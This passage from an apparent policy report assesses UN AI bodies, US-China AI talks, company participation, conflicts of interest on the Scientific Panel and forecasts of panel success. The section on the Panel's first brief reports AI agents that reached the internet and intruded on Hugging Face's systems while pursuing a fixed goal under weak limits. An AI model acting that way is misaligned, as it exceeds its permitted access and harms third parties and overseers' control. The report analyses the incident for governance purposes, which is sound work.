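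The US sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to that meeting, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. So far, American opposition has consisted of a vote, critical speeches and low-level attendance. The US is far from supporting the two bodies, but it has not made a determined effort to close either one.

Trump repeated his general position to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He acknowledged that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described this as a rejection of global rules specifically. On either reading, he is unlikely to support a stronger UN body.

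### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They can hold hearings on the administration's policy towards the UN and include money for UN dues or AI programmes in spending bills. But Trump can veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress cannot tell American diplomats how to vote in the General Assembly or make the president rejoin an organisation. The Senate can approve a treaty only after a president submits it.

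The timing of UN decisions limits what Congress can do for the AI bodies. The Assembly may decide on the bodies' future in the session that opens in September 2027, when Trump will still be in office. The first Panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029, about three weeks after the next president takes over. Governments will therefore have to prepare the next appointments largely while Trump is in office, even if the vote comes later.

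The Panel might still gain from talking to Congress. According to a book review in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Edward Luck, who had long experience of international commissions, argued that commissions claiming to represent all relevant views cannot leave out American conservatives and legislators. He also thought they too often addressed their reports to the UN instead of to the governments that would have to act on them.

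Luck's advice applies fairly well here. The selection rules did not require a balance of political outlooks, and the Panel's two American members are university researchers. A well-known conservative among them might have made the Panel harder to dismiss in Washington. That probably would not have changed the vote, because the US objected to the UN's involvement as well as to the selection. Briefing congressional committee members from both parties seems more useful, since they can outlast an administration.

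### What China, the Group of 77 and the EU want

Developing countries mainly want to build their AI capacity. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. He warned that this did not mean it had given up its core priorities, especially capacity-building and a real part in decisions about AI. In February 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the same group, called for international frameworks that would guarantee developing countries a fair role, and regretted that the US had asked for a vote.

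China took a similar position on its own behalf. Its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China is also setting up its own AI organisation, so it has less reason than most developing countries to depend on the UN.

The EU put more weight on keeping governments away from the science. In 2025 its delegate said it had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of companies, civil society and other groups in the Dialogue. After the vote in February, 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined an EU statement calling on the members to protect that independence. In Geneva the EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

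These priorities also divided governments from nearly all other participants in the consultations before the Geneva meeting. The consultations received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

The EU has got more of what it asked for than developing countries, which got capacity building onto the agenda but not the fund they had hoped for. Capacity building could be expensive for richer countries, unlike scientific independence, which costs them very little.

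China's support should be judged the same way. It has voted for the Panel and nominated centres for the proposed capacity network, which is more than the US has done. In November its president, Xi Jinping, announced $20 million for cooperation within APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group. A comparable gift to the UN's proposed AI fund would be better evidence of support than another statement about capacity.

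China may already be building capacity by releasing open models. Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe thought these models had done more to build it than China's diplomatic commitments had. A ministry that downloads such a model can keep using it whatever happens to relations with Beijing, provided it has the computers and staff to run it. The Chinese companies that release these models have come closer to meeting the report's standard for capacity than the UN's AI bodies have.

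### What Washington and Beijing agreed on AI

The US rejects the UN as a place to govern AI, but it is willing to discuss AI risks directly with China. During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due by November. They also agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

The United States and China published nearly identical statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but they used different terms for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports a White House announcement that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), refers to AI.

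The published commitments on AI are short and leave out most of what would make them work, including limits on AI systems and a common safety test. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

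Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. They met for about an hour, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. It is unclear whether the promised session of the AI dialogue has taken place.

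Even a limited agreement like this could be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could ask whether it was an attack or an accident before they retaliated. The AI channel is narrower than the UN's directory of cybersecurity contacts, but it connects the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models.

The new channel could help or hinder the UN. Tanner and colleagues describe a July meeting of experts who doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the US and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download. The channel is a small step towards such cooperation.

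If American and Chinese officials agree on a working definition of an AI incident, other governments could adopt it through the Global Dialogue, as all UN members later endorsed cybersecurity norms that 20 states had written. But the two powers might decide that a private line of communication between them is enough. Other countries would then have no say in the definition and might never hear about the incidents.

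### Can other countries manage without them?

Middle powers and developing countries can act without waiting for the United States and China. The best example is GeSCI, which didn't need a great power's permission or access to anything secret. A group of governments could do similar work on AI, such as training officials to buy and test AI systems, or checking medical translation in languages that the large companies neglect.

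The Digital Solidarity Fund shows how a fund can depend on rich contributors, because the countries that needed the money most could not supply enough of it. The proposed AI fund has a target of $3 billion, about 500 times what the earlier fund had spent by April 2009. It seems unlikely to come close to that target without large contributions from rich governments or technology companies.

Independence is also harder with AI than with school computers, because governments can keep a computer they buy but often use the most advanced models as a service that the supplier can withdraw. In 2026 the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. These countries had chosen to work with the US, so others can hardly expect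 better terms.

Open models reduce this dependence but don't remove it, because a country still needs chips to run them and foreign developers to build the next version. They also don't help outsiders inspect the most advanced systems inside American and Chinese companies.

A coalition without the two powers could therefore run a training network, test the models its members use, agree on a common form for reporting incidents and write a treaty that binds its own members. It could also set conditions for companies that want to sell in its markets, though the companies might respond by offering less there. But it could not require a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to report a dangerous result from an unreleased model. That would take the cooperation of the government with authority over the laboratory.

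## Does private-sector participation help?

Companies have given UN digital panels expertise, publicity and some money, but no panel appears to have got a company to promise to change its own conduct. AI companies did make such promises in 2024, but at a summit in Seoul outside the UN. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published the safety frameworks they had promised, and the commitments in them were often too vague for outsiders to check.

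Supporters of company participation expect it to make a panel better informed and more likely to get results. The second claim is harder to support, because companies can take part without giving up much. An engineer can explain how AI models are trained, and a chairman can open a conference, without changing the company's products. Donations are usually small by the standards of a large technology company. A promise about conduct, however, could force the company to delay a profitable product or publish test results it would rather keep private. The best evidence that participation works would therefore be a company that acted against its own commercial interests because of a panel.

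### Famous chairs

Craig Barrett, then chairman of Intel, mainly brought publicity to the Global Alliance for ICT and Development. In the introduction to the Alliance's founding texts, edited by Celik, executive coordinator Khan credits Barrett and himself with making its name better known at conferences and in the press. This is hardly a neutral assessment, and the recognition didn't keep the Alliance going.

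Barrett also wrote, sensibly, that countries needed suitable devices, locally relevant content, internet connections and, most of all, skills. But he treated the personal computer as the way onto the internet, and Intel's main business was making processors for personal computers. In much of Africa, phones turned out to matter more. In his preface, he called on industry to develop products for local conditions but didn't say what Intel would do. Intel's help with the earlier ICT Task Force's training courses was more concrete.

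Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired the 2018 High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Gates came from a foundation, so only Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, really represented business experience. He served in a personal capacity, and his support for the report did not commit Alibaba to anything. The chairs' fame probably helped the report get attention, but it did not get the report's designs built.

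The High-level Advisory Body on AI included people with more direct control over AI products. Its co-chair, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and the founder of the start-up Collinear AI, bringing the total to at least five of the 39 members. They too served in a personal capacity, and the body's seven recommendations were mainly for governments and the UN to carry out.

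The Advisory Body's members said they did not recommend an agency with enforcement powers because there was little demand for one. Governments' later reluctance to create even a fund or a network supports this explanation. The presence of company members on the body is not enough to show that they were responsible for the decision.

Companies and technical organisations gave the Internet Governance Forum more lasting help, in money and lobbying, than Intel gave the Global Alliance. They preferred the Forum to an internet run by governments, so they had much more to lose if it closed than Intel did if the Alliance closed.

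### What business asked for in 2019

The International Chamber of Commerce, which says it has 45 million members in more than 100 countries, responded to the 2018 panel's report through its digital policy initiative, ICC BASIS. The chamber supported affordable access for every adult by 2030 and better statistics on who was being left out. It wanted more cooperation among existing organisations, "not the creation of new entities", and asked that, before anyone built a general help desk for governments, there be an analysis of whether it would be useful.

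The panel recommended audits and certification schemes to check that AI systems met engineering and ethical standards. In its response, ICC BASIS supported dialogue and called for "market-driven policies" but did not endorse the audits. A business association needs a position that all its members can accept, so individual companies may have been willing to go further.

The chamber also listed projects that companies ran or supported. In Peru, for example, Telefónica, Facebook and two development lenders had launched a company to build mobile networks in remote areas. Those networks would count as capacity if they kept running, but the companies had not needed the UN panel to start them. The closest thing to a promise about conduct was a set of nine steps against terrorist content online, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft published in May 2019 to support the Christchurch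 Call, an initiative outside the UN.

In 2024, governments left a new Digital Cooperation Forum out of the Compact, a decision fairly close to the chamber's position. Lobbying may explain this, but governments also had their own reasons to avoid paying for another forum.

### Who on the Scientific Panel works for a company

Oweke, the former negotiator who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four of the Scientific Panel's 40 members with primary posts at large US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows who they are:

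- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

At least four of the panel's 40 members come from industry. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. Several of the university researchers have co-founded firms. None of the 40 biographies mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

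The limits on membership do little to control industry's total share. The four employees of US companies are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so they don't count towards the maximum of two Americans. No more than two members can share an affiliation, which stops one company from dominating but would allow 20 companies to fill all 40 seats.

### Rules that stop at disclosure

The Panel's disclosure rule covers financial, professional and personal interests and applies throughout a member's term. An earlier UN draft only encouraged disclosure. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that negotiators made it compulsory in the next version. According to Oweke, governments widely agreed on protecting the Panel from big technology companies.

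The UN General Assembly did not say whether the public may see these disclosures or when a member should stay out of a discussion. It appointed the Russian nominee even though Ukraine's delegate had raised a possible conflict of interest before the first meeting, citing his links to state institutions, including the bank, according to the United Nations.

In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the preliminary report came with no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared this with three other bodies: the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database; the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports; and the IPCC, which keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review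 them. They wanted the Panel to have both published declarations and a committee that could exclude members from particular decisions. Dignum had helped to design the Panel as a member of the Advisory Body that proposed it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties takes a stricter view in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, which concerns a different panel, the experts who advise on enforcing the EU's AI Act. It argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so officials cannot simply "manage" the conflicts of interest. If so, counting company employees misses much of the problem. But companies fund so much AI research that a ban on everyone with industry funding would exclude a large part of the field. Such a ban makes more sense for a panel whose advice can lead to fines than for one that summarises research. For the UN Panel,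 published declarations of interest and a rule on when members must step aside would be a reasonable minimum.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times cast doubt on the UN's assurances. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose work the Panel assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper exposed those ties.

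The acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with what Secretary-General Guterres promised when he presented the nominees. In his *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that all members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". That promise was too strong even without the investigation, because a research director at Meta can give a personal opinion but is not independent of Meta.

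The United Nations' *FAQ* makes a more careful claim, that members must disclose interests that could create a conflict and that this "helps to ensure" impartial advice. A member can have a disclosed conflict without contradicting that statement or the resolution, which requires disclosure but does not ban conflicts. The FAQ also says the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, which protects members from interference by UN officials but does not address the influence of their own interests.

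The Panel named four donors in its July report: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. As Tucker and colleagues noted, the Panel gave no amounts or conditions. A list of names arguably satisfies the resolution's requirement to make contributions public, but it doesn't show whether a donor paid for a workshop or for half the staff.

None of this shows that a donor or an employer changed a finding. The preliminary report criticised companies' control over safety testing, which a captured panel would be unlikely to emphasise. Better evidence of capture would be a draft passage that members weakened after someone with an interest objected. Outsiders can't find such a case or rule one out without published drafts and declarations of interest, which is a good reason for the Panel to publish both.

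### A dispute over the first brief

The Panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September, shows why the uncertainty matters. It examines an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents reached the internet and intruded on systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats this mainly as a failure of the model and gives too little weight to the company's legal responsibility. It argues that the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal and weakly enforced limits.

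The brief is less one-sided than this suggests. It traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and it discusses civil liability and the role of insurers. It also raises difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss and deciding what reasonable care means for a new technology. The argument is largely about emphasis, and both explanations can be right, because a company can be responsible for a system whose behaviour it doesn't fully understand.

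The emphasis could also have arisen without industry influence, since many researchers outside companies share Bengio's concern about losing control of AI. But a critic who suspects influence can't check who drafted the brief or what interests they declared. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so undeclared interests could do more damage in the briefs.

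### Does the Panel need company members?

The usual argument for including companies is that they have the data and systems the Panel needs to study. The July report relied heavily on evidence from developers, including benchmark scores, though it warned that developers test their own products. Excluding company researchers would leave the Panel just as reliant on that evidence, but with fewer members who know how the tests work and could warn colleagues when a score means less than it seems to.

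Appointing a company's employee to the Panel, however, does not give the Panel access to the company's data. Members serve as individuals, and the resolution gives them no right to unpublished results. An employee who knows about a problem in an unreleased model may also be obliged to keep it secret. Oweke mentions accusations that some large companies have suppressed their own employees' unfavourable research. The fact that companies hold the data is therefore a better argument for a data-sharing agreement than for putting their staff on the Panel. The Panel can also consult outside experts informally, so it could question company researchers without letting them help write the conclusions.

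Critics can fairly object that companies get prestige and early knowledge of the UN's thinking and owe nothing in return. The UN keeps looking for famous executives. In July 2026, ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwanda's president as co-chairs, according to the newsletter Impact AI. Salesforce's chief scientist already sits on the Scientific Panel. It is too early to judge the commission, but Barrett's experience is a reason to ask what Salesforce has agreed to do.

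A few company researchers probably improve the Panel's work, as long as they don't work on passages about their employers' products. They are unlikely to change what their employers do.

### What AI companies promised in Seoul

The most relevant comparison is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

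*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Each company would assess the risks of its most advanced models, including before release, and set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable". It would explain what it would do if a model reached them, and would not develop or deploy the model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Companies also agreed to publish frameworks setting this out. A company that kept these promises might have to give up a product, a far stronger commitment than any UN panel obtained.

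*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, listed six signatories without a framework in December 2025: the three Chinese companies, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Excluding these eight leaves 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%, more than a year after the summit.

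The Seoul summit did not prompt all 12 frontier AI safety policies. Some companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They would probably have continued without the summit.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, and the scores were low. They accept that this may be natural in a young field, because they were comparing AI companies with industries that have managed risk for decades. A more serious problem is that many of the commitments are so vague that it is hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Companies also set their own thresholds,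 so a company could keep its promise simply by choosing high ones.

Four AI developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in the UK to let outsiders test their models before release. In April 2024, three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Seoul commitments therefore fail this report's test for a binding commitment, and it is unclear how far they have changed companies' behaviour. But they improve on a seat on a panel because the companies themselves signed them and promised something specific enough for METR to name those that had not delivered. Legislators have also begun to build the frameworks into reporting requirements, as Stelling and colleagues note, which could turn some voluntary promises into legal duties.

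The Global Dialogue could ask companies for promises like these without new powers, since companies already take part. It would learn more from the answers if it set a deadline and published a list of the companies that missed it.

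## How far can these cases support a prediction?

The cases support a few broad predictions, mainly that an advisory panel will not produce binding rules by itself. They don't support precise odds, because there are only 14 cases to score, many of them involve the same governments and officials, and changing one score can change which explanation looks best.

### The cases in one table

The table leaves out the 2003–2005 summit and the Compact, which are not bodies, and the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which are too new to score. It adds GeSCI, the Broadband Commission and the two working groups on enhanced cooperation. All the cybersecurity groups share one row because each continued the work of the one before it.

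The rules for scoring the three explanations are:

- **Mandate and funding:** yes if member states wrote or requested the mandate, or if a donor or UN agency had committed itself to supporting the body for several years.
- **Great powers:** yes if both the United States and China gave active support, with votes, money or compliance.
- **Companies:** yes if companies or their employees were members, or took part on equal terms with governments.

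The outcomes follow the three yardsticks. "Temporary" means nobody intended the body to last, and a question mark means the score is doubtful.

| Case | Mandate and funding | Great powers | Companies | Lasting | Binding | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT Task Force | Yes | No? | Yes | Temporary | No | No? |
| Task Force on Financial Mechanisms | Yes | No? | No? | Temporary | No | No |
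| Working Group on Internet Governance | Yes | No | Yes | Temporary | No | No |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | No | No | Yes | No | No | No? |
| Internet Governance Forum | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | No | No? |
| Global Alliance | No | No? | Yes | No | No | No? |
| Enhanced cooperation groups | Yes | No? | Yes | Temporary | No | No |
| GeSCI | Yes? | No | No? | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Broadband Commission | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
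| Dubai conference | Yes | No | No | Temporary | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity groups | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes? | No | No? |
| Cybercrime committee | Yes | No | No | Temporary | No | No |
| High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | No | No | Yes | Temporary | No | No |
| Advisory Body on AI | No | No? | Yes | Temporary | No | No |

Five cases have at least one "yes" outcome: the Forum, GeSCI, the Broadband Commission, the Dubai conference and the cybersecurity groups. An explanation fits a case if the factor it names is present in a success or absent in a failure. By this count, great-power support fits ten cases, mandate and funding fits nine, and company participation fits only four.

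Great-power support seems to be the best predictor, but mostly because it was nearly always absent and most of the cases failed. Predicting failure every time would be right in nine of the 14 cases. Company participation scores low partly because companies usually sat on advisory panels while governments negotiated among themselves, and the score is not evidence that companies do harm.

The clearest pattern is that all five successes had a mandate or committed support, and all four cases with neither failed. But even this pattern could be luck, because ten of the 14 cases had at least one of these. Five cases picked at random would all come from those ten about one time in eight.

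Changing one score can change which explanation fits the most cases. The cybersecurity groups score yes for a lasting institution only because of the new Global Mechanism. If that score becomes a no, constant pessimism fits ten cases, more than great-power support (nine) or mandate and funding (eight). Future events may also turn a no into a yes. If the cybercrime convention gets the 37 ratifications it still needs, mandate and funding will fit ten cases and great-power support nine.

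GeSCI had core funding but no mandate from UN member states, so it would be an exception to a rule that success requires a mandate. Survivors like GeSCI and the Broadband Commission are also easier to find than similar initiatives that failed early.

No case had both great-power support and company members, so these cases provide no evidence of how such a body would perform. No body with company members produced a treaty, and no case produced both a binding commitment and lasting capacity.

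### Putting a number on the next panel

Eight UN digital governance bodies that advised governments but did not negotiate for them have finished their work, and none led directly to a binding rule. They are the ICT Task Force, the Task Force on Financial Mechanisms, the Working Group on Internet Governance, the Global Alliance, the two enhanced cooperation groups, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and the Advisory Body on AI.

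Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a forecast. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in eight attempts, the formula gives a chance of success of (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 1 in 10. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate stays above zero even when nothing has succeeded yet. It assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first attempt, and that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

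A forecast of 1 in 10 is much too precise. With only eight attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 28%, even if all the assumptions hold. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, lowers the forecast to about 1 in 18.

The attempts were not independent either. The Global Alliance succeeded the ICT Task Force. The financing task force and the internet governance group reported to the same summit, and the enhanced cooperation groups inherited one of that summit's disputes. The Advisory Body on AI grew out of the Secretary-General's response to the 2018 panel. If we count the eight attempts as three, the rule gives 1 in 5. This estimate is higher only because we have less evidence of failure. A strict definition of an expert panel, with members serving in a personal capacity, also leaves about three cases, so it gives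 the same estimate.

A bigger problem is that none of the eight panels had the power to make rules, and most were never meant to lead to any. Another purely advisory panel would therefore have almost no chance of directly producing a binding rule, whatever the formula gives. The record of the eight is nearly irrelevant to a body in which governments negotiate a treaty.

Of the three sets of negotiations in the table, one produced a treaty that is in force, so Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 5 chance that another would do the same. Counting the eight cybersecurity groups separately makes ten attempts and lowers the chance to 1 in 6. Both figures are well above the near-zero chance for a purely advisory panel, so we can be fairly confident that the type of body matters, though much less confident about any percentage.

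### What larger studies of commissions add

The 14 cases would be more convincing if panels on other subjects had similar results. Evans (2013), in *Commission Diplomacy*, reviewed 36 international commissions and panels on security, development and governance that reported between 1969 and 2009. None was about digital technology. Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, had been directly involved in six of them. He judged all 36 from that experience and earlier research, without scoring each one.

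Evans found surprisingly few clear cases of a report leading directly to government action. His best example is the Brundtland Commission of 1987, which made "sustainable development" a common term. It led to the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, which led to the biodiversity convention and the Kyoto agreements on climate change, though governments still had to negotiate those treaties themselves. Brundtland is the only one of the 36 that he clearly links to new treaties, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 19 chance that the next such commission will lead to any.

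In his view, a commission's success depends on a clear task, a well-run process and good timing. Very broad mandates usually reduce its impact, and famous chairs are neither necessary nor sufficient. He also thinks it makes little difference who sponsors a commission. This is some evidence against the mandate explanation, although a commission that lasts two years needs secure support less than a permanent forum does.

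Panels can lead to new institutions fairly quickly. The International Institute for Peace's *Science-Politics Interplay in High-Level Panels* describes a 2004 panel on security threats that proposed a Human Rights Council and a Peacebuilding Commission, both of which were created. The paper credits Kofi Annan's personal involvement, a research team with direct access to the members, and the 2005 World Summit, where governments endorsed many of the recommendations. The internet governance group had a similar advantage that year because it also reported shortly before a summit.

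Devpolicy was much more sceptical in August 2012. It looked at seven recent high-level bodies, several of which had reported, and found that none of the reports had made a discernible impact. But one of those reports was only seven months old, and the 2018 digital panel would also have looked like a complete failure seven months after it reported.

Von Einsiedel and Fong list five factors behind successful panels in a six-page review of the UN's experience over about 25 years:

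- an unmet demand that the panel can address
- balanced membership
- a good report
- skilful handling of the politics
- follow-up

They also recommend using panels more sparingly, since panels are valuable partly because they are rare. The UN has since appointed several panels on digital technology alone.

In his study of UN reform commissions, Edward Luck also stressed follow-up. Evans quotes his advice that a "final" report should come around the middle of a project. Luck judged overall, in a passage quoted by Policy Options, that commissions have had more effect on how people think about global issues than on "specific policy choices". The digital cases fit this quite well. Governments still use the 2005 definition of internet governance, but they never adopted any of the same group's models for overseeing ICANN.

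Buitelaar and Ponzio, in *Mobilizing Smart Coalitions*, compared three commissions with two campaigns and found that reforms were more likely to succeed when varied partners worked on them over a long period. The Forum's supporters among companies, engineers and civil society are a good example.

The agreement among these studies is encouraging, but their advice is hard to turn into a forecast. People who had worked on commissions or for the UN wrote several of the studies, and most of the lessons come from outcomes that were already known. For example, "good handling of the politics" is easy to recognise once governments have accepted a report. A fair test would score new panels on the five factors before they reported and compare those scores with the results ten years later.

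Even when governments adopt a panel's recommendation, the panel may have had little influence. Global Policy Forum argues that panels generally tailor their conclusions to please the United States and other powerful countries. If so, some of their apparent successes are recommendations that governments would have accepted anyway.

### How long international organisations last

Studies of formal organisations have much larger samples. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. Of these, 61 had been replaced by a successor, as the ICT Task Force was, and 48 had gradually stopped operating, as the Global Alliance did.

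Only 47 of the 561 organisations, about 8%, died within ten years of their founding. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies created by other international organisations, which excludes almost every case in the table. She cites an earlier study that found such bodies died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The 8% figure therefore probably underestimates the risk that a UN digital body will die in its first decade.

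In her statistical analysis, technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than economic ones, and organisations with many members were less likely to die than those with few. A technical body open to every UN member should therefore have better odds of survival. However, the link between membership and survival may partly arise because successful organisations attract members.

Survival is also a low standard. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. It counted an organisation as alive in a year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted. If it met but its members traded less than predicted, it was a "zombie". Across all the years, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

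Trade depends on much more than one organisation's work, so the line between living and zombie organisations is rough, and it would be even harder to draw for a discussion forum. The Internet Governance Forum, for example, meets every year, but whether it is alive or a zombie in Gray's sense depends on whether good discussion counts as output. The Global Alliance was at best a zombie by 2012.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real independence and worked in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that American diplomats received for working there. The digital cases give this idea only mixed support. The Digital Solidarity Fund nearly collapsed in Geneva, while GeSCI survived a move to Nairobi.

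Research on countries that leave international organisations is relevant to the great-power explanation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises as a larger share of its members leaves. But when the dominant power in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, and many of these powers later return. Stronger organisations may be better at surviving such a loss, and the data end in 2015. Still, the finding about dominant powers is consistent with the record of the UN's AI bodies so far, which have kept working despite American opposition.

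### Is AI different?

The Scientific Panel may have more in common with scientific panels on other subjects than with the digital bodies in the table. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has worked since 1955 with money from the regular budget. The committee cannot regulate, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its findings to shape safety standards. The paper also says the IPCC's reports provided the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement on climate change.

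These examples are a good reason not to dismiss advisory science. They are also among the best-known successes, so they don't show how often such panels succeed. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after governments created the IPCC, and diplomats had to negotiate it. The comparison makes it more plausible that an AI panel will eventually influence binding rules, but gives little reason to expect this soon.

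Higher stakes are another reason to expect a different result. Governments that worry about losing control of AI systems have more reason to accept limits on AI than they had to accept limits on domain names. But high stakes also increase the reward for staying ahead of a rival. States appear to have broken the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, even though every country depends on its own infrastructure.

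AI also changes faster than earlier subjects of UN talks. A treaty on AI that took as long as the cybercrime convention could be obsolete before it took effect, especially if it set limits for particular models or tests. Velasco and colleagues argue that AI needs faster reports and a wider mix of expertise than traditional science panels have provided. They add that experts do not yet agree on what AI is or what it could do, which makes any policy unstable. The pace of change seems more likely to favour definitions and standards that governments can revise quickly than to create a sense of urgency.

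Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, which could make rules easier to apply. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of them. But control over the internet's root zone file was even more concentrated, and that did not help the UN, because the US government gave up its authority only on its own terms. Similarly, if an agreement on AI needs only the United States and China, they may not need the UN to reach it.

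Finally, a disaster could change what governments are willing to accept. Evans writes that the Brundtland Commission gained momentum from the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Bhopal gas leak, which both happened while it was working. But he also describes a commission on humanitarian intervention that was about to publish its report when the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention away from its subject. Its main idea, the "responsibility to protect", survived partly because Evans was later appointed to the 2004 panel and could promote it there.

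Shocks can also destroy organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations died at unusually high rates around the two world wars, although governments founded many new ones soon afterwards. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers the years up to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. In the digital field, the Snowden disclosures probably helped end American oversight of the root zone file without giving the UN a larger role. A serious AI accident would be more likely to help the UN if governments already had a specific proposal to adopt and did not blame one another for the accident.

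AI's higher stakes and the small number of leading developers probably make some international rules more likely than they were for earlier digital technology, but they do less to raise the chance that those rules will come from a UN panel. The clearest sign of a break with the past would be a binding limit that both the United States and China accepted for their own companies, because none of the 14 cases produced one.

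## What do the cases imply for each proposed AI body?

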